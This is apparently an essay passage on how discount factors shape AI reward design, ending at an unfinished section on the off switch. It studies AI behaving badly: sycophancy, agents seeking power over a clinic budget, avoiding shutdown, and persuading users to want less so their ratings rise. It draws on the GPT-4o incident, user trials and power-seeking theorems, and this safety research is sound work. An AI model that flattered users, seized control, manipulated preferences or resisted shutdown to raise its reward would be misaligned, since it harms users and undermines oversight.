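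But suppose a century at −100 points a year would permanently raise flourishing from 4.99 to 5 points a year. The gain would take about a million years to make up for the loss, and an agent with γ = 0.999999 would refuse. A Blackwell-optimal agent would accept, because a permanent gain of any size outweighs any finite loss when γ is close enough to 1. The average-reward and overtaking criteria also favour accepting.

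### What no formula can do

Difficulties like these led the economist Tjalling Koopmans to defend discounting without relying on partiality. Starting in 1960, he asked which rankings of endless streams satisfy a few conditions. In the standard version, small changes at every date make only a small difference to the ranking, improvements count, periods in which two streams agree don't affect how they compare, and delaying both streams by the same amount doesn't either. Only discounted sums with γ below 1 satisfy all four conditions. The last two make the weights geometric. The first makes them shrink over time, because without discounting a tiny improvement at every date adds up to an infinite difference.

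In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that no complete ranking of endless streams of well-being can be continuous in Koopmans's sense, count every improvement to any generation, and also be impartial, so that a stream's rank stays the same when two generations swap their levels of well-being.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra strengthened the result in 2003 by dropping the continuity assumption. They proved that no formula can give every stream a number while counting every improvement and treating generations impartially, even if the streams contain only 0s and 1s. Their proof uses as many streams as there are points on a line, ordered so that each has a 1 wherever the earlier ones do and infinitely many more. Changing a single 0 to a 1 in any of these streams must raise its score. But the new score must stay below the scores of all later streams, because each of those is better after at most one swap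 of two generations, and a swap can't change an impartial score. Each stream therefore needs its own gap on the number line, and the gaps can't overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, and there are fewer fractions than points on a line, so there aren't enough gaps for all the streams.

| Rule | Impartial between generations | Counts every improvement | Ranks every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ below 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
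| Long-run average (lowest recurring value if it never settles) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overtaking | Yes | Yes | No |

Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a ranking with all three properties exists, but mathematicians later proved that nobody can write one down explicitly, so an agent can't use one.

These theorems support discounting less than they seem to. Greaves credits Partha Dasgupta with the most practical reply, that an arbitrarily small rate is enough to satisfy them. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent would do, so the theorems can't justify a rate of 1 per cent. Humanity will also die out eventually, and if the agent's model includes any constant hazard of extinction, the expected total is finite. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the permanent gain of 0.01 points a year is worth less than 10 points, so an agent with γ = 1 would refuse the bad century.

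That protection fails if the model allows even a one-in-a-million chance that the hazard is exactly zero. A steady stream of flourishing then has an infinite expected total, and the comparison breaks down again. A designer who sets γ to 1 should therefore also add a very small discount and check that the agent's choices don't depend on its exact size.

### One life and many

A eudaimonist has good reason to reject pure time preference within a life. If flourishing belongs to a complete life, a woman's seventies are as much a part of that life as her thirties. Discounting would also favour lives that decline over lives that improve. The agent should account for her chance of dying before seventy in its model of her health rather than in the discount rate.

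Timing can still matter for other reasons. Learning the piano at eight is usually better than learning it at seventy, because it leads to more years of playing and perhaps to friendships with other musicians. Greaves similarly argues that health is more useful early because healthy people produce things that help to produce more. An agent that predicts these later benefits will favour early lessons even at γ = 1. If the designer lowers γ, the agent will give less weight to the years of playing that made the early lessons worthwhile.

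People sometimes prefer to have their own pleasures sooner, and a desire theorist might want the agent to respect this preference. Greaves thinks such preferences look irrational and doubts that public bodies should defer to them. A eudaimonist can agree that the preference doesn't change what is good for the person and still insist that an assistant shouldn't overrule her about her own savings.

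Across lives, the eudaimonist can object to the order in which the formula adds things up. It combines everyone's well-being at each moment, discounts it, and then adds up the moments. Greaves observes that even utilitarians would normally work out how well each person's life goes as a whole first, and only then add the lives together. If $L_i$ is the value of person $i$'s whole life and $a_i$ is the weight on that person, the objective becomes

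$$V = \sum_i a_i L_i$$

This expression has no γ. If two lives are equally good and one begins a century later, the agent can weigh them differently only if the designer gives the two people different weights. A promise or a family tie could justify that, but a date of birth alone couldn't.

Eudaimonism doesn't settle what the weights should be. Aristotle's account explains what makes a life go well for the person living it, and it gives friendship a large place, which supports caring more about some people than others. It also counts justice among the virtues, and a just person doesn't leave her debts to strangers just because they haven't been born yet. How much she should give up for them depends on what people owe each other, which a theory of the good life can't settle alone.

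## Learning about long-run flourishing from short-run evidence

A designer can choose a defensible discount rate and still get a short-sighted agent, because γ only weights the rewards that the agent receives. If nobody finds out how people fare in the months after they talk to an assistant, those months produce no reward for γ to weight. The easiest evidence to collect about an answer is a rating, which people give within minutes.

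### What a rating contains

Suppose Maya asks an assistant whether she should leave her job to open a bakery. She gives five stars to an answer that praises her courage and three to one that asks how she would pay the rent in a slow winter. Six months later the bakery may have closed, but the developer will have trained the assistant on her ratings before then.

Maya's rating does take some account of the future. It depends on what the conversation was worth to her at the time, $u_0$, and on how well she now expects things to go:

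$$\text{rating} \approx u_0 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{Maya}}\Big[\sum_{t\geq 1}\gamma^{t}u_t\Big]$$

The designer wants the same expression, but with what will actually happen in place of Maya's forecast. An answer can raise her rating by improving her future or by making her more hopeful about it, and hope is usually easier to produce. Training with a higher γ makes the agent give more weight to Maya's later ratings, but those ratings also depend on her forecasts. The problem remains even if Maya discounts the future exactly as the designer would like.

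### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

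OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can favour a flattering answer over a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 7 on the primary signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while the flattering answer scores 4 and 9. If thumbs ratings have a share $w$ of the total weight, the frank answer scores $7 - 2w$ and the flattering one $4 + 5w$. The flattering answer wins only when $w$ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

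Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. But that test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. We should expect a model trained to please people in the moment to pass such a test. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

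In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. That is plausible, but the case doesn't isolate the cause, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. The problem was also easy to catch, because the behaviour was obvious within days. A developer would get no such warning about an assistant that left people slightly worse off after a year.

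### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for slower effects. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three AIs, all running on the same version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The sycophantic AI supported the user's views, the neutral one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one offered counterarguments.

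People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They answered questions after every session and every week. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. The effect size, $d$, is the difference between the groups divided by a measure of how much people vary.

| Outcome | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
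| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions, out of 7 | 5.51 with the sycophantic AI, 5.70 with the neutral one | 0.20 |
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic AI | 0.19 |
| How much more people felt understood by other people than by the AI | 0.13 points with the sycophantic AI, 0.56 with the neutral one | 0.25 |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference | 0.03 |
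| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

These are small effects. If the scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would report higher social satisfaction than one from the sycophantic group about 56 per cent of the time.

In the session ratings, however, people found the sycophantic AI's conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore have favoured the AI whose users were less satisfied with their social lives.

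Ibrahim and colleagues measured how inclined people said they were to ask the AI for advice. Their trial can't support Ruan and colleagues' report that people were more likely to return to sycophantic chatbots, because the experimenters fixed the number of sessions.

Another reason for caution is that social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though the researchers had registered it in advance. They also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. And the people without an AI answered only the first and last surveys, so there are no weekly social satisfaction figures for them. The trial showed that a sycophantic AI did worse than a neutral one, but not whether people would have been more satisfied with no AI.

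It is also unclear what the lower scores mean for flourishing. People spent as much time with others as before, and may have had equally good conversations but judged them by a higher standard. On a hedonist theory, being less satisfied is a loss either way. An Aristotelian would want to know whether people had become worse friends, which three weeks of self-reports can't establish.

### Showing raters what happened next

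One remedy is to delay the rating until the rater knows how things turned out. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate them. They trained small language models to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The shopping version works like this:

1. A simulated shopper needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see their features, but the shopper can't.
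2. The shopper buys one of the three or leaves without buying.
3. A world model, which predicts what happens next, reveals whether the purchase meets the shopper's need.
4. A language model acting as the rater compares two such episodes, including their outcomes, and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice the rater picked.

The third step works because the world model isn't given what the chatbot told the shopper. A false claim about resolution can raise the shopper's hopes without changing the simulated television. The world model may still make mistakes, but nothing the chatbot says to the shopper can cause them.

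Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and one on ratings given in hindsight, with 200 people. Their measure of true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
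|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence that hindsight helps when a purchase has a clear requirement and the result is known quickly.

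It is much harder to apply the method to a whole life. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation covers $N$ steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. Without the factor $\gamma^{N+1}$, this is the largest difference there could be, so the factor gives the worst possible error as a share of that maximum. With a daily γ of 0.99, a month of hindsight leaves a possible error of 73 per cent and a year leaves 2.5 per cent. At 0.9999, which suits an outlook of about 27 years, a year of hindsight still leaves 96 per cent. The real error may be far smaller, but the more a designer cares about the distant future, the less a short simulation guarantees.

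The method might also miss the kind of harm that Ibrahim and colleagues found. In Liang and colleagues' model, a conversation affects later outcomes only through what the person then does. That assumption makes sense for televisions, but the people with sycophantic AIs spent as much time with others as the neutral group and were still less satisfied. A simulator that tracked only their actions would have missed this difference. If the designer includes the conversation in the simulator's input so that it can predict such effects, the chatbot regains a way to influence its own score.

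### Short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes

A designer could instead look for a surrogate, a quick measurement that reliably predicts the slow outcome. The designer would follow some people long enough to record both, check how well the measurement predicts the outcome, and then reward the agent based on the measurement.

A surrogate can predict a long-run outcome and still be a poor guide to which actions improve it. Suppose that among a tutor's past students, each extra point on a weekly quiz went with an extra half point on an exam a year later, so the designer counts each quiz point as half an exam point. Drilling past questions raises quiz scores by 20 points and does nothing for the exam. Teaching the method raises quiz scores by 8 points and exam scores by 10. Under this surrogate, drilling counts for 10 exam points and teaching for 4, so the tutor chooses drilling.

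What the designer needs is for the quiz score to capture everything about the lesson that matters to the exam. In symbols, if $S$ is the surrogate, $Y$ the later outcome and $a$ the agent's action, the requirement is

$$P(Y \mid S, a) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Past records can't establish this for actions that nobody had yet tried. A capable agent may find such an action because it has learned to raise $S$.

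In the human test of hindsight training, for example, immediate satisfaction was significantly correlated with true utility among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not among those who used the one trained on immediate satisfaction. A developer who had validated satisfaction ratings on the first chatbot would have been wrong to rely on them for the second.

Feeling understood is another tempting surrogate, because in human relationships it tends to accompany intellectual humility and other benefits. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic AI made people feel more understood, but it did not make them more intellectually humble or make them feel more understood by other people. Feeling understood may therefore fail as a surrogate when people talk to chatbots, even if it works for friendships.

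Ibrahim and colleagues' data suggest a better candidate, the gap between how understood people feel by other people and how understood they feel by the AI. In their analysis, a narrowing gap accounted for 41 per cent of the effect on social satisfaction. But they randomised which AI people used, not how understood people felt, so this is weaker evidence about causes than the trial's main comparison. Before basing an agent's reward on the gap, a designer would need to test whether changing it in other ways has the same effect.

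### Asking the same people again

The most direct remedy is to keep measuring the same people, perhaps with the questions used in flourishing surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues did this for three weeks and found an effect that the session ratings had not shown. Extending the method to months or years requires many participants and a long wait for results.

A trial needs about $16/d^2$ people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ with one measurement per person. That is 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2 and 6,400 for an effect of 0.05. Repeated measurements reduce the number needed, and dropouts increase it. About 16 per cent of those in the AI groups didn't complete every session, even though they were paid and the trial lasted only three weeks.

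Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, roughly one every ten weeks. A six-month study of one version would finish after the company had replaced it, so the results would help only if later versions behaved similarly.

A developer can use a long trial to choose which of two models to release, but the trial gives little guidance for training either of them. If someone has 12 long conversations and ends up less content with her friends, her final score won't show which reply was responsible. The developer also needs a suitable comparison group. Ruan and colleagues point out that a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues compared ways of interacting with a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without one.

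Even a perfect record of how people rate their lives can be misleading. Someone whose expectations rise may give their life a lower score when nothing else has changed, and an agent could raise later scores by lowering people's expectations or changing what they want.

### What choices reveal

A designer who distrusts ratings might watch what people choose instead. In their final study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

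Such choices are hard to interpret when one option pays off later. Suppose Ines watches television every evening instead of studying Portuguese, which would start to reward her in ten weeks. If television is worth $a$ to her now and Portuguese $b$ when the benefit arrives, a consistent discounter chooses television whenever

$$a > \gamma^{10}\,b$$

We can infer only this inequality from her choice. If her weekly γ is 0.99, she values Portuguese at most 1.1 times as much as television. If it is 0.9, she might value Portuguese almost three times as much. Or she might be weak-willed. She could then value Portuguese ten times as much, care about next spring as much as tonight, and still watch television.

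An assistant should treat these cases differently. If Ines simply prefers television, it should leave her alone. If she is weak-willed, she may welcome a reminder or a lesson short enough to start tonight. If she discounts the future heavily, the designer has to decide whether to respect her impatience or give her later enjoyment its full weight.

More evidence would help, such as Ines asking a friend on Sunday to hide the remote control until Friday. A simple love of television can't fully explain that request. But the designer still has to decide whether Ines judges her interests better on Sunday or on Tuesday, and can't determine this from her choices.

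More data on a person's behaviour would not by itself show what she wants, because someone who skilfully pursues her wants could behave identically to someone who has the opposite wants and reliably acts against them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to learn, from one set of data, both what someone wants and how she turns her wants into actions.

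Designers often avoid the problem by assuming that people choose what is best for them. Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, objects that this assumption makes addiction impossible by definition. He built a simulation in which an agent has needs ordered by Maslow's hierarchy, from shelter up to self-actualisation. The agent goes to the most attractive source it knows of for its current need, and stays until that need is met or a more basic one becomes pressing. In the "adversarial" version, Lehman adds sources of belonging that are more attractive than the others but satisfy the need more slowly.

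These rules make time spent a poor measure of value. Suppose satisfaction of the need for belonging falls by 1 point per step, while a good source restores 10 points per step and an engineered substitute restores 2. The agent gains a net 90 points in 10 steps at the good source but needs 90 steps at the substitute. An observer who assumes that people spend time on what benefits them would conclude that the substitute is nine times as valuable. The example shows how a product could gain people's time by meeting their needs badly, though it is only a model and Lehman doesn't claim that Maslow's hierarchy is literally true.

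### The wrong discount factor

Suppose the designer knows that Ines is a consistent discounter and needs only her discount factor, γ. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, normally requires a value for γ, and even a small error in it can matter. If Ines is indifferent between one good today and another in 100 days, a daily γ of 0.99 implies that the later good is worth 2.7 times as much to her before discounting as the earlier one, while a γ of 0.98 implies 7.5 times as much.

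Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for the standard models of behaviour, an algorithm must have exactly the right discount factor to guarantee that the reward it infers has the same best policies as the true one. They presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would do little harm, but two years later they proved otherwise for general reward functions. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the algorithm can't guarantee an error below 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that the inferred and true rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways.

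The reason is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Let $B(s)$ be the balance in Ines's savings account in state $s$. If she discounts at $\gamma_a$, adding $c\,[\gamma_a B(s') - B(s)]$ to her reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ changes nothing about what she does, because the additions cancel over time. An algorithm that assumes $\gamma_a$ therefore can't tell from her behaviour how large $c$ is. But suppose she really discounts at $\gamma_p$. The addition can be rewritten as

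$$c\,[\gamma_a B(s') - B(s)] = c\,[\gamma_p B(s') - B(s)] + c\,(\gamma_a - \gamma_p)\,B(s')$$

At Ines's true discount factor, the first term on the right still cancels over time, but the second doesn't. If $\gamma_a$ is 0.98, $\gamma_p$ is 0.99 and $c$ is 1,000, the second term subtracts 10 points for every pound in the account. An assistant that used this reward with her true discount factor would have a strong reason to empty her savings. If $c$ were −1,000, it would have an equally strong reason to hoard them. The algorithm would score both rewards as equally good explanations of her behaviour.

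An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would probably not choose a $c$ of 1,000. The theorem shows that accuracy isn't guaranteed, but not how large the error would typically be. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid the problem, if the set still contains the true one. For example, if only one kind of event earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. A good life has more than one kind of rewarding event, so that restriction won't help here.

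Other mistakes are less dangerous. One standard model assumes that people make random errors but choose better options more often. Skalse and Abate had already shown that an algorithm using this model can be wrong about how error-prone someone is and still rank policies correctly. Errors about how much someone discounts the future matter more, and researchers' estimates of this discounting vary widely. It is an open question whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounters, who keep changing their minds.

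### Whether the brain's rewards are the right target

Suppose an algorithm could go beyond Ines's choices and identify the rewards from which her brain learned to value things. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin asks whether an AI should aim at these rewards. He defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. Food, injury and some kinds of social contact have such value from the start, while people learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

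Butlin's test is whether a life that scored highly on reward would be good for the person living it, and there is some reason to think it would. Such a life would probably contain plenty of food, little physical suffering, and good relationships, if social rewards require real ones. Some psychologists also think people find learning itself rewarding, so the life might include knowledge and growing abilities, the goods he thinks are most likely to be missing.

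He gives three reasons for pessimism. First, the brain produces its own reward signals from what a person perceives, so directly stimulating it could produce a high-reward life. Second, if pleasure is itself the reward, a life of simulated pleasures in Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine" would score highly, though many philosophers think such a life would not be good. Third, people seem to learn values through several systems, which may use different rewards, and the whole framework may be a poor model of human choice, so there may be no single reward function to find.

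The first two reasons depend on disputed accounts of reward and pleasure, and a hedonist could accept the experience machine. For a eudaimonist, however, the target looks wrong even if those accounts are mistaken. The brain's rewards explain how Ines came to care about her friends and her Portuguese. But whether she is living well depends on what she does with those attachments, which the signal that helped her form them may not measure.

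### What developers have made public

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to its posts on the GPT-4o update, the document explicitly discourages sycophancy and includes honesty and transparency among its principles. OpenAI also promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't explain in either post how it would measure long-term satisfaction, how many weeks or months counted as long-term, or how much weight it gave each reward signal.

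OpenAI was more specific about testing. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a model's release over problems with its behaviour or personality, even when users seemed to like it. These tests would probably have caught the April update. But they only assess a model's answers, so a model could pass them while its users slowly lost touch with their friends.

Anthropic has published research on how people ask its Claude models for personal guidance. Ibrahim and colleagues cite its finding, based on tens of thousands of real conversations, that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. Developers can use this kind of research to decide where to look for harm, but they would have to contact people again later to find out what happened to the relationships.

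OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, which respects their right to decide how an assistant talks to them. But most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' final study chose the sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives. A developer that treats such choices as evidence of what serves people best will repeat the mistake OpenAI made with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

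## What a far-sighted agent gains from power, influence and resisting correction

Suppose an agent helps to run a village clinic, and Φ measures how well the villagers are doing. The agent earns 1 point a day. It could instead spend five days gaining control of the clinic's budget, helping nobody in the meantime, and then earn 1.1 points a day for ever. That plan is better when $1.1\gamma^{5}$ exceeds 1, or when γ is above about 0.981. The agent cares only about the villagers, and Φ gives no points for controlling the budget, but the agent still has an instrumental incentive to gain control, meaning a reason to seek it because it helps to obtain reward later.

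Patience also affects how much control the agent seeks. Suppose it can repeat the five-day effort, and each round adds another 0.1 points to what it earns per day. At γ = 0.98 it never begins. At γ = 0.99 it completes ten rounds before it starts helping anyone, and at γ = 0.999 it completes 190, which take 950 days. The later benefits might justify the wait if Φ is accurate. But the villagers lose their say in how the clinic runs, and if Φ leaves out that say, the agent will sacrifice it like any other missing dimension.

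### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in a state $s$, they imagine drawing a reward function $R$ at random from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, work out how much an agent starting in $s$ could get by acting perfectly, and average over the draws:

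$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}$ is the return of the best policy for $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change its current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Their main example is a small graph, which we can picture as a robot at a junction with three one-way doors. One door leads to permanent shutdown. The left door leads to a room with two spots, A and B. The robot can stay at A indefinitely, but it must return to A after each visit to B. The right door leads to another room with two spots, where the robot can stay at either one or move between them. The reward for each spot is a random number between 0 and 1.

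A robot that has shut down gets the same reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average. A robot in the right room can stay at the better of two spots, and the larger of two such random rewards averages 2/3. A robot at A can also choose the better spot for its next step, but if that is B, it can be there only every other step. Its power at A is therefore $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$.

| Where the robot is | Power, γ near 0 | Power, γ = 0.5 | Power, γ near 1 |
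|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left room, at A | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Right room | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A short-sighted robot that cares only about its next step is equally well placed in either room, but a patient robot is better off in the right-hand room, where it can stay at its favourite spot.

Patience affects the choice of door in a similar way. With γ near 0, the robot picks whichever door has the highest reward just behind it, so each door is best for a third of the random reward functions. With γ near 1, the reward just behind the door matters far less than where the robot can end up. Shutdown is then best for about 24 per cent of reward functions, the left room for 29 per cent and the right room for 47 per cent.

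### What the theorems cover

Turner and colleagues prove more general results without assuming that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. An action "tends to be" optimal if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative.

Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold at every γ. The right room contains a copy of everything the robot can do in the left room, so going right tends to be optimal however patient the robot is. But few environments have such symmetry. Their results cover many more environments at γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters, because they need only compare the places where an agent can end up. A state that the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, is only one of those places, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.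 They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They write that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power takes power away from others.

The theorems concern optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their surroundings. Turner's (2022) thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results to a wide range of other decision procedures, so they don't require perfect optimisation. But designers don't choose reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people usually try to specify a good one.

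Thorstad (2026) develops this last point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose a patient robot values shutdown at 3, the spots in the left room at 2 and those in the right room at 1. It will shut itself down. Most ways of shuffling these values among the three outcomes would lead it to one of the rooms instead, but the robot acts on the values it has. We can therefore infer little about a particular agent from the theorems unless we have reason to think it could easily have had the shuffled values.

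Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and from which it can't return. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland. If so, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sensible robot wouldn't favour Dreamland, because its states are all much alike, then counting states isn't a reliable guide to how agents will respond to shutdown either.

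These objections weaken predictions about agents whose goals we don't know. They matter less to a designer who has written down Φ and γ, because she can check the incentive directly. The clinic agent seeks the budget because of its own reward function, not because of what most reward functions favour.

Thorstad is more persuasive about how much power an agent would seek. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent that wants a clinic's budget to help its patients needn't want to rule the village. Whether it seeks that further power depends on how much weight Φ gives to what the villagers would lose.

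### Persuading instead of teaching

Influence over people can be as useful to a patient agent as money. Recall the tutor that can answer a student's questions for 1 point a step or teach her, earning nothing for ten steps and 2 points a step afterwards. It teaches once γ is above about 0.933. Now give it a third option, to persuade her that she never needed to understand the subject. This earns nothing for 30 steps, and then she reports 3 points a step, because she has come to want less. The return is

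$$V_{\text{persuade}} = \frac{3\gamma^{30}}{1-\gamma}$$

Persuading beats teaching when $\gamma^{20}$ exceeds 2/3, which requires γ to be above about 0.980.

| γ | Answer | Teach | Persuade | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 7.0 | 1.3 | Answer |
| 0.95 | 20 | 23.9 | 12.9 | Teach |
| 0.97 | 33.3 | 49.2 | 40.1 | Teach |
| 0.99 | 100 | 181 | 222 | Persuade |

The tutor teaches only when the discount factor γ is between about 0.933 and 0.980. Without discounting, it teaches when the horizon is between 20 and 70 steps and persuades when the horizon is longer.

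This is a problem for a designer who has accepted the case against pure time preference and set γ close to 1. The agent then values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, so it chooses whichever plan leads to the highest reported score in the long run. If some way of changing people permanently raises their reported score above what real help can achieve, a sufficiently patient agent will choose it even if it takes years. A designer could lower γ to 0.97, but the fault lies in counting the student's 3 points at face value, and a lower γ would also make the tutor give up any lesson whose benefits take too long to appear.

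### Three effects of the horizon

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such cases in general. It adds to the usual model a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward $R_{\theta}$ depends on θ, which the agent's actions can change.

In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates this at first and rates it at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later dose at +100. If the AI counts Bob's rating at each step and doing nothing is worth 0, then $T$ steps of conspiracy theories are worth

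$$-100 + 100(T-1) = 100(T-2)$$

The AI therefore converts Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. With an infinite horizon, it does so whenever γ is above 1/2.

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects:

- **What the agent can do.** A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. An agent trained over 20 steps can't learn a method of persuasion that takes 30.
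- **What is worth doing.** Influence often has an early cost and a later benefit, so a longer horizon makes it more worthwhile. The tutor could complete its persuasion within 40 steps, but it gains from doing so only when the horizon exceeds 70.
- **Which costs the agent counts.** Some influence pays at once and does harm later. A recommender system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because disappointed users stop trusting its recommendations.

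They also prove a result about the second effect. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind, and the agent can irreversibly move her from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough. The tutor meets this condition, since 3 is more than 2.

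The third effect could reverse the tutor's choice. Suppose the student is content for 100 steps after the tutor persuades her, then regrets never having learned the subject and reports only 0.5 points a step. Without discounting, persuading is the best plan only when the horizon is between 70 and 170 steps. With a longer horizon, the tutor goes back to teaching. But this happens only if her regret lowers the tutor's reward, so a longer horizon can't help if the persuasion works so well that she never has regrets.

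### Whose judgement counts

Once the student stops wanting to learn, she may disagree with her earlier self about how well her life is going. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing between such judgements, including the six in this table.

| Whose judgement the agent maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
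| The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores whatever earlier selves objected to |
| The person's at the start | Can lock her into views she would have outgrown |
| The one she would have reached without the agent | Gives up on helping her to improve her judgement |
| The person's at the next step only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
| Every possible self's, requiring all of them to prefer the result to inaction | May forbid the agent to do anything |

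An agent that goes by the person's judgement at the start gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it can still change her in ways she comes to hate. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that maximises his original wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he dislikes his life as a poet.

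A eudaimonist designer might prefer another of their eight options, which is to pick one judgement as correct and use it throughout. A theory of the good life gives the designer grounds for the choice, because it can explain why the student who gave up has lost something, however content she is. Carroll and colleagues have no objection if the chosen judgement is right, but they point out that maximising by that judgement can still move people away from it, as happens to Derek.

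The strictest rule in the table would stop the AI from converting Bob, because his original self objects. The rule would allow teaching if both versions of the student thought being taught was at least as good as having no tutor. But it also gives every possible self a veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce. If the tutor could turn the student into someone who despises learning, that hypothetical person could block the lessons.

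### Patience and the off switch

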